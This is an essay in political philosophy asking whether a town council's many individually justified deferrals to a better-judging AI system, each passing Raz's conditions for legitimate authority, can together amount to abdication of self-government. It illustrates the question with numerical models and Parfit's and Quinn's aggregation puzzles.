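# Whether Justified Deferrals to AI Can Add Up to a Loss of Self-Government

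## Authority as a service and the puzzle of many deferrals

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) devised the service conception of authority, a theory in legal and political philosophy about when one person or body has the right to tell another what to do. He held that an authority is legitimate when people who follow it do better at what they already had reason to do than they would by working things out for themselves. Raz was thinking mainly of governments and the law, but an AI system that judges better than the people who consult it also seems to be a candidate for legitimate authority. On a single matter, the theory seems to clearly imply that they should follow it. The theory runs into difficulty when one system judges better on a great many matters.

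Suppose a town council makes 100 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant planning permission, what to charge for parking, when the buses run, which bridge to repair first and which youth club loses its grant. An AI system is the better judge of each kind taken singly. Whatever the council ought to achieve with the buses, for example, it will achieve more of it by adopting the system's timetable than by drawing up its own. So the council votes to adopt whatever timetable the system produces. It then does the same for parking charges and eventually for every other kind of decision, each time for an equally good reason, until the councillors still meet but have nothing left to decide.

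People in the AI industry are arguing about a much larger version of this. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive much less once statistics show that the machine is the safer driver. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Amodei's reply to the report, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and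 wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination to efficiency or security. Both the wish to hand decisions over and the wish to stay in charge have counterparts in Raz's theory.

### Raz's two conditions

Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority* (*Minnesota Law Review*), asks how anyone can have a duty to subject their will and judgment to someone else's. Raz answers that they can on any matter where two conditions both hold. The normal justification condition is that the subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to them anyway by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so. The independence condition is that, on that matter, conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself.

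In this theory, a reason is whatever counts in favour of an action, and it need not be a wish or a motive. People can overlook their reasons or get them wrong, so someone else can be better at serving those reasons.

Raz's example is the regulation of drug safety. Everyone has reason not to swallow, prescribe or sell a drug that will seriously damage the liver, but hardly anyone can run a clinical trial. A competent regulator can, so people who follow its rules avoid dangerous drugs more reliably than people who rely on their own judgment. This satisfies the normal justification condition. The regulator also meets the independence condition, because it matters far more that the permitted dose of a painkiller is safe than that each patient works it out personally.

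Authority of this kind varies by person and by subject. A pharmacologist who knows a compound better than the regulator does will not conform better to reason by following the regulator on that compound, and expertise in drug safety does not give anyone authority over road traffic. So the natural unit for assessing authority is the field, a class of decisions, such as drug safety or road traffic, over which someone claims authority.

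The independence condition can fail where the normal justification condition holds. A matchmaker with a superb record might find people better spouses than they find for themselves, but the choice would still be theirs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The independence condition holds easily for a member who is indifferent to water toys, but it might fail for a member who cares about them and for whom settling the club's rule would be an important exercise of autonomy. In Raz's terms, both conditions plausibly hold for the self-driving car, while the independence condition fails for the decisions that Amodei would keep in human hands even at some loss of quality.

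Placani points to a later passage in which Raz allows that the two conditions are not always sufficient for legitimacy and that other moral considerations may bear on it. On Placani's reading, subjects must also be able to form a reliable belief that an authority is legitimate.

### Why a directive replaces reasons

According to the dependence thesis, another part of the theory, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they are to do. Those reasons can support a directive indirectly, and the authority may also give some weight to its own administrative needs. In the council's case, a ruling on which bridge to repair first should rest on corrosion, traffic, money and the ambulance route, because the council itself ought to have weighed those factors. The software vendor's hope of selling more sensors should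 not affect the ruling.

Pre-emption follows on from this. A binding directive replaces the contrary reasons that the authority was meant to weigh, so the subject does not weigh them again. In Raz's traffic example, a driver's hurry is a real reason to go faster, but the people who set the speed limit were supposed to weigh drivers' hurry against the danger to everyone else. A driver who accepts the limit and then weighs the hurry again counts it twice. Placani reports Raz's comparison with the legal doctrine of *res judicata*, under which the parties to a case cannot reopen what a court has settled. A directive has this effect only within the authority's jurisdiction, and even a trivial reason keeps its ordinary force outside it.

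The usual argument for following the directive, rather than treating it as one weighty reason among others, appeals to track records. Suppose the council must approve or refuse 200 planning applications a year. On its own it would get 160 right, the system would get 190 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will then disagree on about 46 applications, with the system right on 38 of them and the council on eight. If the council always follows the system, it gets 190 right. If it overrules the system in every disagreement, it is back to 160, and if it overrules half of them at random, it gets about 175. Overruling the system improves the council's results only if the council can tell which disagreements are likely to be among the eight.

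Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this argument for AI systems and then resists it. Lange writes about what to believe and Raz about what to do, but the argument has the same structure. Lange would have people treat an AI system's output as one reason to combine with their own, and hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the field where the system has proved itself; there are signs of bias or repeated error; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. These are, in effect, ways of looking for the eight. Where none of them applies, Lange too would have the user defer, so a council that followed this advice would still defer often if the system were good enough.

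### Advice, deferral, delegation and abdication

Handing decisions to AI can mean several different things. If the council reads the system's proposed timetable, considers it alongside the bus drivers' complaints and makes up its own mind, it is taking advice. Deferral means letting another's judgment, rather than one's own, settle what one does on a matter. The council may have excellent grounds for deferring, and the deferral can be temporary.

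Delegating a task is different from deferring. A council that delegates gives the system a job but still judges what the job is for and whether the result is good enough. One real council came close to deferring. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes how the 35-member council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an act in 2023 that ChatGPT had written from a 49-word prompt. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who typed the prompt, didn't tell his colleagues until afterwards because, he said, they would otherwise never have put the proposal to a vote. The secrecy is troubling, but the councillors had the text in front of them and voted on it, so the decision was still theirs. If they had made a habit of passing such drafts unread, they would have been deferring, regardless of how they recorded the decision.

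Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in administrative law, which governs public agencies. Legislatures have long delegated work to agencies with more expertise, but agencies can drift from their original goals, so the law has rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may hand over, and which procedures keep the agency to its purpose. These rules depend on someone outside the agency still judging its work. For the same reason, the kind of work involved doesn't settle whether a machine is doing tasks or governing, a distinction that Amodei's reply relies on and that Castro thinks the industry finds increasingly hard to maintain. A system that draws up a bus timetable is doing a task if the council judges the result, but it is deciding how the town's buses run if the council has stopped judging.

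Abdication is the state of people who neither make nor can effectively take back enough decisions to count as governing themselves. No single deferral amounts to that, at least for a body with 100 kinds of decision to make. A lot of the difficulty comes from the vagueness of "enough". The ability to take decisions back matters too, because a council that could resume setting the timetable next week is in a different position from one that could not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar process, which it calls "accumulated delegation", in which decisions that are each reasonable together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI systems do. But it is about permanent disempowerment, where no realistic means of recovery will ever exist again. Abdication need not be permanent. A town that could not take its decisions back for 30 years would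 have abdicated, even if it did so in the thirty-first.

### Whose self-government

Self-government here means actually directing one's own affairs, whether as a person or as a people. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how a person could lose it one choice at a time, by letting an AI system decide what to eat for dinner, whom to date, what job to do and how to vote. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people cannot be collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so.

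People can lose collective self-government while keeping control over their own lives, and the reverse is also possible. The residents of the council's town might freely choose their own jobs, friends and dinners while nobody in the town has any say over its roads. Or they might run the town together by public vote and let an app arrange everything else in their lives. The two are not fully separate, because voting is among the things a person might hand over, and a town where most residents did so would have elections without much collective choice.

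The theory is somewhat harder to apply to the council case, which concerns a people's self-government. "Deciding for oneself" has a fairly clear sense for a patient or a driver. But a council decides on behalf of the people who elected it, so it is not obvious whose independence the independence condition should protect. Raz discusses a related criticism in his 2006 article. According to the journal's summary, the most common moderate criticism of the service conception is that it overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent could create such a bond, or whether belonging to a community and identifying with it could constitute one.

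### The puzzle

Stating the puzzle cleanly requires two assumptions that many people would dispute. The first is that the AI system is the better judge of each matter, and that the council can know this. The second is that its outputs can be binding. Rabanos and Spaić report that much legal philosophy, including Raz's, makes law depend on an author's intention to create it. They argue that language models have no intentions, but conclude that law can exist without such an intention. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that exercising authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, and leaves the matter open. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) objects that treating a system as legitimate just because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization".

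That last objection is serious, because on the service conception authority depends largely on good performance. Still, anyone who accepts one of these objections can reject the council's first deferral, and for them the number of deferrals is irrelevant. The councillors can also easily get around the worry about intention in practice by passing each output themselves, unexamined, which supplies the intention that the machine lacks. If both points are granted, the argument runs as follows.

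1. Each of the council's 100 deferrals, taken singly, passes both of Raz's conditions.
2. A deferral that passes both conditions is not wrong.
3. Once the council has made all 100, it governs nothing.
4. For a town's council to govern nothing is a serious loss.
5. So the town suffers a serious loss through a series of steps, none of which was wrong.

This is not a formal contradiction. People sometimes suffer losses without having done anything wrong, as when a sensible investment fails. But the council's loss was not bad luck. Every deferral turned out exactly as well as the council expected, anyone could have seen where the series was heading, and each deferral was justified under the theory that was supposed to determine when to submit to another's judgment.

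Critics have long complained that the service conception justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a version of this complaint from Scott Hershovitz, who objects that the normal justification condition gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. The council's case is different because the dictator's fault lies in how he rules, and a theorist could try to exclude him by adding a requirement of democratic procedure. The council met that requirement, since its members voted on each of the 100 handovers, and a majority was right every time.

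There are four ways to resist the conclusion. The first is to deny premise 4, on the ground that a town whose every decision is better made has lost nothing it had reason to keep. The second holds that the service conception already limits the total, since the independence condition gets harder to meet as deferrals accumulate. This reading can appeal to Raz's remark about "too many" decisions. The third denies premise 2 and holds that self-government is a standing a people has, which the service conception has no way to count, so a deferral can meet both conditions and still contribute to a wrong. The fourth holds that premise 1 does not stay true, because deferral on this scale destroys the understanding and the checks that justified it. It draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes states that shed human input bit by bit until citizens cannot follow their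 own laws without AI.

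## How acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole

A town can make 100 worthwhile deferrals to AI and still end up worse off. This can happen in several ways, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the others. The differences are easiest to see with numbers, though these are illustrative because nobody has a unit for a people's self-government. They also put self-government and good decisions on a single scale, which some philosophers would reject.

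### Costs that grow with each deferral

Suppose that each deferral benefits the town by 1 unit, because the AI system decides better than the council would, and that n deferrals together reduce the town's self-government by n²/50 units. The loss then grows faster than the number of deferrals, which is plausible because decisions affect one another. A council that has handed over only the bus timetable can still adjust parking charges, road repairs and planning permissions in response to it. But when the council has only two decisions left, giving up one removes half of its remaining influence.

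The first deferral causes a loss of 0.02, so it is clearly worth making. A council that uses the separate test judges each deferral as if it were the only one, so it puts the loss from each at 0.02. All 100 pass, and the council expects a net gain of 98. The town actually gains 100 and loses 100²/50, or 200, for a net loss of 100.

A council that uses the running test judges each deferral in light of those it has already made. The nth deferral adds (2n − 1)/50 to the total cost, which is the difference between n²/50 and (n − 1)²/50. The 25th adds 0.98 and is just worth making, but the 26th adds 1.02 and is not. The council therefore stops after 25, with a net gain of 12.5, the largest possible.

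| Deferrals made | Cost of the latest one | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 26 | 1.02 | 13.52 | 12.48 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 200 | −100 |

The 26th deferral is no worse in itself than the others, so a council that searched its 100 deferrals for a bad one would not find one. The harm a deferral does depends only on how many came before it, so whichever kind of decision comes up 26th will fail the running test, though it would have passed if it had come up first.

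Dividing the total loss equally among the deferrals would mislead the council. The 100 deferrals cause a loss of 200, so equal division assigns 2 to each, which is more than the 1 it gains, and every deferral counts as a mistake. The council would then refuse even the first, and miss the 12.5 it could have had. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) treats this way of counting as the first of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". In one of its cases, 100 miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise them. A fifth person could join the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed. Equal division credits the fifth with 20 lives for joining, which looks better than saving ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining saves nobody and leaves the other ten to die.

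The general problem is usually called the tyranny of small decisions, after the economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. It ran in all seasons and all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. In May 1959 the railway closed the line for lack of revenue, to the dismay of commuters (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). Each traveller had decided about each trip separately, assuming the train would still be there for the next snowstorm. Kahn suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He thought the pledges would have exceeded what people actually spent on fares, in which case the town lost a service it would willingly have paid to keep.

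The ecologist William Odum later applied the idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions, although nobody decided to destroy half of them.

The council is better placed than the travellers were, because it makes all 100 decisions itself and can at least keep count of them. A traveller who counted his own car journeys could not have saved the line, since so many other people were making the same choice.

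### Costs that show up late

Keeping count helps only if the council knows how much it has lost through its recent deferrals. It may not find out for years, for instance because the town wants only what the system recommends during that time. Suppose that the loss from each deferral becomes visible only 30 deferrals later, and that the council uses the latest loss it has seen as its estimate for the next one. When it considers the 55th deferral, it has just learned that the loss from the 25th was 0.98, so it goes ahead. When it considers the 56th, it learns that the loss from the 26th was 1.02, so it stops. By then it has gained 55 and lost 60.5, a net loss of 5.5.

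More generally, a delay of d deferrals reduces the best possible result, 12.5, by d²/50. A delay of ten deferrals reduces the town's gain by 2, which is tolerable, but a delay of 25 eliminates the gain entirely.

The outcome depends on how many deferrals the council makes before it sees a cost, so the speed of the handover matters as much as the number of years. If costs take three years to appear and the council makes five deferrals a year, the delay is 15 deferrals and the town still ends up 8 ahead. At ten a year, the same three years produce the −5.5. At 20 a year, the council makes 85 deferrals before it stops, which leaves the town at −59.5.

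A council with some foresight could avoid this. In the example, each deferral does 0.04 more harm than the one before, so after a few deferrals the council could work out that the 26th will do too much. Real harms are unlikely to grow so evenly. Parfit's fishermen, who share a lake, catch more for a few seasons by fishing without restraint, and then all their catches collapse until they cannot feed their children. While the good seasons last, experience seems to support fishing harder. The people of Ithaca also had no small warnings to extrapolate from, because the loss from driving came all at once when the line closed.

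### Costs that fall mostly on others

A council may also see all the harm to its own town immediately and still help bring about a bad result. Suppose there are 1,000 towns, and each one that defers to AI on its buses gains 1 unit of benefit but takes 0.01 units from every town, itself included. If they all defer, each town gains 1 unit and loses 10. The loss might arise because each council that stops planning its own buses leaves less work for transport planners, so every council finds it slightly harder to hire someone who can check a timetable.

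Each council sees a gain of 0.99 and defers. Once all 1,000 have deferred, each town has gained 1 and lost 10, for a net loss of 9. A council that foresees this still has no selfish reason to refuse, because its town would lose 9.99 if it refused while the other 999 deferred.

The running test doesn't help here if each council counts only the effects on its own town. A town that defers loses 0.01 by doing so, whether no other town has deferred or 999 have. But all the towns together lose 10 from that same deferral, and anyone who counted the total loss would refuse the deferral.

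Parfit's commuters are in the same position. Each can drive to work or take the bus, and the roads have no bus lanes. A commuter who drives saves some time but delays 1,000 other people by two seconds each, a total of more than half an hour. Most people would think two seconds too little to matter morally, so they drive, and everyone spends a long time in traffic every day. Parfit thought that ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does serious harm gives somebody grounds for complaint. When a harm is spread across enough people, nobody has much of a complaint against anyone in particular.

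He offers two explanations of what the commuters do wrong. One is that each driver imposes many two-second delays, which add up to a large loss. The other is that the drivers belong to a group that together causes the loss. Either explanation works for both the commuters and the 1,000 towns.

In other cases, we can explain why an act is wrong only by considering it together with other acts. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the person. Neither shot made any difference given the other, so if we considered only the effects of each act, we would have to conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act makes no difference given the others.

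The same could be true of a single council. Suppose a town stops governing itself once its council has deferred on 80 of its 100 kinds of decision, and the council has deferred on all 100. The town would still have lost its self-government if the council had kept any single one of these kinds of decision for itself.

### A boundary with no exact place

In the examples so far, the town's loss has a definite size and, at least in principle, happens at a definite moment. Abdication may be different, because it has no exact boundary. A town governs itself if its council decides all 100 matters and does not if the council decides none, but nobody could name the deferral that ends its self-government.

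Suppose that governing itself is worth 200 to the town, that each deferral gains 1, and that no single deferral ends the town's self-government. A council that has made 62 deferrals and uses the running test weighs a gain of 1 against no loss, so it makes the 63rd. It reasons the same way each time until it has made all 100, which together gain 100 but end self-government, for a net loss of 100. The council using the separate test lost the same amount when each deferral did more harm than the last, but this council took every earlier deferral into account.

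*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man in this position. He agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increase from one setting to the next is too small for him to feel. Each week he may try out as many settings as he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one, for which he receives $10,000. He can never move it down.

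At setting 0, moving to 1 seems an easy choice, because he will feel no different and be $10,000 richer. The same is true at every later setting up to 999. If he always takes the money, he will finish with $10 million and in constant pain for the rest of his life, and he would gladly give all of it back to return to 0. He therefore prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers the lowest setting to the highest. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive.

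The self-torturer always knows how many steps he has taken. The weekly trials show him what the higher settings feel like, so none of the harm reaches him late, and all the pain is his own. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares him to someone who passes a doughnut shop every day. One more doughnut will make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, however many he has already eaten. When the harm grows with each deferral, by contrast, the 26th does far more harm than the first.

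White also considers a one-off choice between two neighbouring settings, with the extra $10,000 for the higher one. It would be reasonable for the man to take the higher one, whichever two he was offered. So if going all the way to 1,000 is a mistake, as almost everyone agrees, the mistake has something to do with the repetition. White thinks it fairly clear that the man should advance a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad, though philosophers disagree about what makes it rational to stop.

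Parfit describes a version with many people instead of one. At first, 1,000 torturers each had their own victim, and each turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day every victim was in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffered just as much, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks it obvious that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as before.

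Parfit also shows why we cannot infer that the steps are harmless together from the fact that each is harmless alone. That inference needs two assumptions. One is that pain cannot get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. The other is that "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step, so that if the pain before each turn of the switch is at least as bad as the pain after it, the pain at the start is at least as bad as the pain at the end. Together they imply that the torturers' victims end the day no worse off than they began it, which is absurd. Parfit gives up the first assumption, because he thinks a person can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. Someone who gives up the second must accept that acts can together make a pain much worse even though none of them makes it worse. A council that defends all 100 deferrals on the ground that none of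 them ended the town's self-government makes the same inference and faces the same choice about which assumption to give up.

A harder case for Parfit is the torturer who turns up alone one morning. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as 500 presses of the button would cause, and he presses it once. Parfit was inclined to think that he acts wrongly, but many people he knew disagreed because this torturer belongs to no group that causes the suffering. A newly elected council that inherits 62 deferrals from its predecessors and adds one more is in a similar position. If the harmless torturers act wrongly because they belong to a group, it matters whether successive councils count as one agent or several.

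### Whether some step must make a difference

Many philosophers doubt that these cases are possible as described. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that if a series of acts makes things worse, at least one of those acts must have made things worse. Kagan is defending consequentialism, the theory that people should judge acts by their results. The theory would be hard to defend if people could produce a terrible result through acts that each had no bad result.

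His argument uses a torture machine with 1,000 switches. With all the switches off, the victim will say he is not in pain. If flipping one switch never made any difference to how he feels, he would have to give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to 1,000. But with 1,000 switches on he is in agony and says so. His answer must therefore change somewhere along the way, if only from a confident denial to a hesitant one, and at that point a single switch has made a difference to what he feels.

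Kagan then explains how to act without knowing which step makes the difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more birds to be reared and slaughtered, so buying one chicken causes, in expectation, one chicken's worth of suffering. Parfit also says it is a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high or when people run the same risk many times. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk in every component of every reactor would soon cause a catastrophe.

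If Kagan is right, the council does have a place to stop. Suppose it is sure that one deferral between the 41st and the 90th will end the town's self-government, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. The 41st then has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a loss of 200. That is an expected loss of 4 against a gain of 1, so the council should stop at 40. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues similarly but allows that the harm may come gradually. On that account, either a few contributions trigger large changes or many each make a very small difference, and the expected loss is much the same. If the loss of 200 is spread evenly over the 50 deferrals, it again comes to 4 for each.

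There can be a breaking point even if where it falls depends on luck, such as whether an experienced town clerk happens to retire that year. A stronger objection is that Kagan's argument is about how things feel, and he says himself that it does not solve the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Removing a grain may visibly change a pile without settling whether it is still a heap. Self-government seems more like being a heap than like being in pain. If someone asked the councillors after every deferral whether the town still governed itself, their answer would have to change at some point, but that would show only the point at which they lost confidence that it did.

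In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) supports Kagan by arguing that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but opposes him by arguing that people may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing an imperceptible threshold need not do any harm that counts. This is a serious problem for Kagan where the harm is pain. It is less serious where the harm is a loss of self-government, because a people can lose it without noticing, and those who value it would still regard it as lost.

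Whether the council can calculate an expected loss depends on which theory of vagueness is correct. On the epistemic view, "governs itself" has an exact boundary that nobody can know, so the next deferral can have a 1 in 50 chance of crossing it. On supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Every precise version of "governs itself" puts the boundary somewhere, so it is true that some deferral ends the town's self-government, but not true of any particular deferral that it does. If there is no fact about which deferral it is, it's unclear what a 1 in 50 chance would be a chance of. In three-valued logic, which adds a third value between true and false, the first threshold separates towns that clearly govern themselves from borderline cases, and the loss from crossing it may be much less than 200. So Kagan's remedy works best on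 the epistemic view, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary words have such hidden boundaries.

None of this helps a council that has already made all 100 deferrals. The town has lost its self-government whether or not there is an exact boundary. If there is one, the deferral that crossed it caused a loss of 200 for a gain of 1.

### Permissions and duties

Permission to do each of several things does not imply permission to do all of them. If a hospital needs at least one of its two surgeons on call, either may take Sunday off, but not both, and nobody thinks this shows that one of the permissions was a mistake. Likewise, if Raz's two conditions show only that the council may defer on each of 100 matters, it does not follow that it may defer on all of them. In the surgeons' case, unlike the self-torturer's, it is obvious when the second surgeon's permission lapses.

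Duties, by contrast, are usually thought to combine. If someone ought to visit her mother and ought to pay her rent, then she ought to visit her mother and pay her rent. Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle. On Raz's theory, a legitimate authority's directives are binding, so a council subject to such an authority has a duty to follow its rulings. If the council has a duty to follow the system on each of 100 matters, and duties combine, then it has a duty to follow the system on all 100.

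In a 1965 essay, *Ethical consistency*, Bernard Williams rejected the principle that duties combine. He wanted to make room for real moral conflicts, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Fives (2024) explains the problem with the example of Agamemnon, who was obliged to sacrifice his daughter and also obliged not to. If duties combine, he was obliged both to sacrifice her and not to sacrifice her, which nobody can do. Many philosophers hold that people are never obliged to do what they cannot do, and conclude that one of Agamemnon's obligations was not real. Williams thought both were real, so he denied that duties combine.

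Later writers have tried to keep more of the principle. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about moral conflict but finds the complete rejection of agglomeration too crude. He would let duties combine subject to the condition that "ought" implies "can". Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends the principle for any two duties that are consistent with each other, but not for the "ought" that expresses expectation. In that sense, each ticket in a large lottery ought to lose, but it isn't true that they all ought to.

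These compromises do not help the council. Agamemnon could not do both of the things he was obliged to do, but the council can easily adopt all 100 of the system's rulings together, including the timetable and the parking charges. The restricted principles therefore apply to the council as fully as the original principle does. Williams's complete rejection of the original principle would block the inference, but he rejected it because of moral conflicts that the council does not face.

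A council that wants to avoid a duty to defer on everything has two better replies. The first is that it never had all 100 duties at once. When the harm grows with each deferral, the running test supports only the first 25, so there is no 26th duty to add. This reply fails when the boundary is vague and every deferral passes the test. The second reply is that a duty to follow the system's rulings doesn't include a duty to ask for them. The council has no ruling on the buses to follow until it asks for a timetable, so it may still be free to decide how many rulings to ask for.

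## The view that justified deferrals leave nothing to object to

By the end of the example the councillors have nothing to decide, which is a serious loss according to premise 4. Someone who rejects premise 4 can reply that the town has lost nothing, because the buses run on time and the right bridge gets repaired first, so the residents have everything they had reason to want from a council. On this view, using the earlier numbers, each deferral gains the town 1 unit and takes away no self-government worth counting, so 100 deferrals leave it 100 units ahead.

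### What judgment is for

Raz supplies the main argument for this position, although he probably would not have taken it so far. In his 2006 article he holds that people value their capacity to judge because it secures conformity with reason. If so, someone who follows a better judge still achieves that purpose, just as a carpenter who can estimate the length of a shelf by eye loses nothing by using a tape measure.

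The argument applies to the whole series of deferrals as well as to each one. The councillors' ability to draw up timetables and rank bridges was valuable because it served the residents, and the residents are now better served on all 100 matters. So a defender of the view can avoid the mistake in the case of the harmless torturers, which was to infer that the whole is harmless because each step is.

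But the argument does need the loss of self-government to be zero, not just smaller than the gain. Losses that start out small can still outgrow the gains, as they did when each deferral took away more self-government than the last. Robert Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur argues that even if Raz's answer to Wolff succeeds, it balances authority against autonomy and does not entirely remove the tension between them. If Gur is right, people who defer for excellent reasons still give something up, and those losses could add up.

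Raz's independence condition also counts against the claim that nothing is lost, since the condition would have no purpose if deciding for oneself were only ever a means to deciding well. A defender can answer that it protects a small class of choices, such as whom to marry, where making the choice oneself is part of what makes the result good, and few people feel that way about which bus to take.

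### Relying on others for most things

People already defer to others on most matters. Nobody thinks a woman is unfree because she trusts signalling engineers to keep her train safe, takes the tablets her doctor recommends, or relies on a court to settle a dispute with her landlord.

Much of this deferral involves no orders. In *What is the problem with authority*, Owens observes that when he follows his doctor's advice, he lets the doctor make the decision for him, even though there is no command or obedience. An AI system could likewise decide everything a town does while only giving advice.

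Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, explains that people live this way because deliberating about every action would take up all their time, and they would often get the answer wrong. Deferring over some ranges of decisions leaves them with a manageable number to think through. Quigley, a critic of Raz, thinks that people with no special expertise can sometimes see that an authority's rule does not fit their case. One example is someone who cannot help a sick relative a few streets away because a pandemic travel boundary runs between their homes. Quigley would therefore replace binding deference with a habit of obedience, which people interrupt when something seems wrong. Even then, they would follow the law most of the time without thinking about it.

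Deferral also frees attention for whatever a person cares about. Someone who never has to think about her tax return has more time to be with her children or play the piano, which nobody else could do for her. This argument is weaker for a council, whose only business is making decisions. The hours it saves on bus timetables are useful while it still has a youth club to discuss, but they are of no use to it as a council after the 100th deferral, when it has nothing left to decide. The defender will reply that the councillors can spend the time on their own lives, which is fair if the council was only ever a means to good roads and buses.

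### What it costs to keep a decision

Suppose that the council has handed over 25 kinds of decision and resolves to hand over no more. It still decides where the town's ambulances wait between calls. Its choice leads to 12 avoidable deaths a year, and the system's would lead to nine. It would be hard to justify three more deaths a year to the families by saying that the council wanted something left to decide.

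Mills attributes to Amodei and others the view that refusing to hand over control to AI becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person can.

The council might try to avoid victims by keeping only decisions in which mistakes hurt nobody, such as what colour to paint the benches, but a town that decided only such things would hardly be governing itself. The decisions that make self-government worth having are mostly ones in which people suffer if the council gets them wrong. Even a badly set parking charge can waste money that would have paid for another ambulance. A limit on deferral that protects much of self-government will therefore have victims, and this is the hardest of the arguments for the view to answer.

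Critics can reply that people do accept worse decisions so that they can decide for themselves. Few countries would agree to be annexed by a better-run neighbour, even if its hospitals saved more lives. Castro reports that Amodei drew a similar comparison in his November post, arguing that even if an autocracy could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. But people also have reason to fear annexation and autocracy because both put them at the mercy of other people. A defender of the view can say that a machine has no interests of its own to pursue at their expense.

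### Rule by automation

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automation can make people freer and more equal. Their argument covers any process, with or without AI, that replaces officials' discretion in administering or enforcing the law or judging cases under it. Red-light cameras are a simple example.

Sparks and Jayaram begin with the rule of law, which protects people from the whims of their rulers. This protection is incomplete because someone has to decide how a law applies to each case. The police may search a person on "reasonable suspicion", for instance, a standard so vague that the authorities will often defer to the officer who applied it. An automated system has no moods or agenda, and nobody has to flatter it. Sparks and Jayaram therefore think that using such a system reduces domination, meaning subjection to another's arbitrary will.

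Their argument about equality bears more directly on premise 4. They borrow the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea that people can have equal influence over a decision by having none at all, as in a lottery for military service. Kolodny also sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations, because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines. By this standard, residents who have no say over their buses at least have equal influence over them.

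One objection is that an automated system is a tool of the people who design or install it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that, even if this is so, those people must set their criteria in advance and cannot adjust them for a particular person. They add that, for the system to serve the public, the people's representatives should put it in place, it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept, and citizens should be able to contest its decisions.

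That last condition creates a difficulty because appealing to a human official brings back the official's discretion, which Sparks and Jayaram say may be a reason to automate appeals too. The same reasoning would apply to any further appeal. A society could therefore automate the entire administration of its laws without the argument failing at any step.

Sparks and Jayaram's argument does not extend to making laws, because it assumes that citizens have equal influence over what the laws are. A town that followed their advice could let a machine fine motorists, but residents or their representatives would still set the speed limit. The council in the example has also handed over that decision, so it needs a stronger defence than theirs.

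### Handing over government issue by issue

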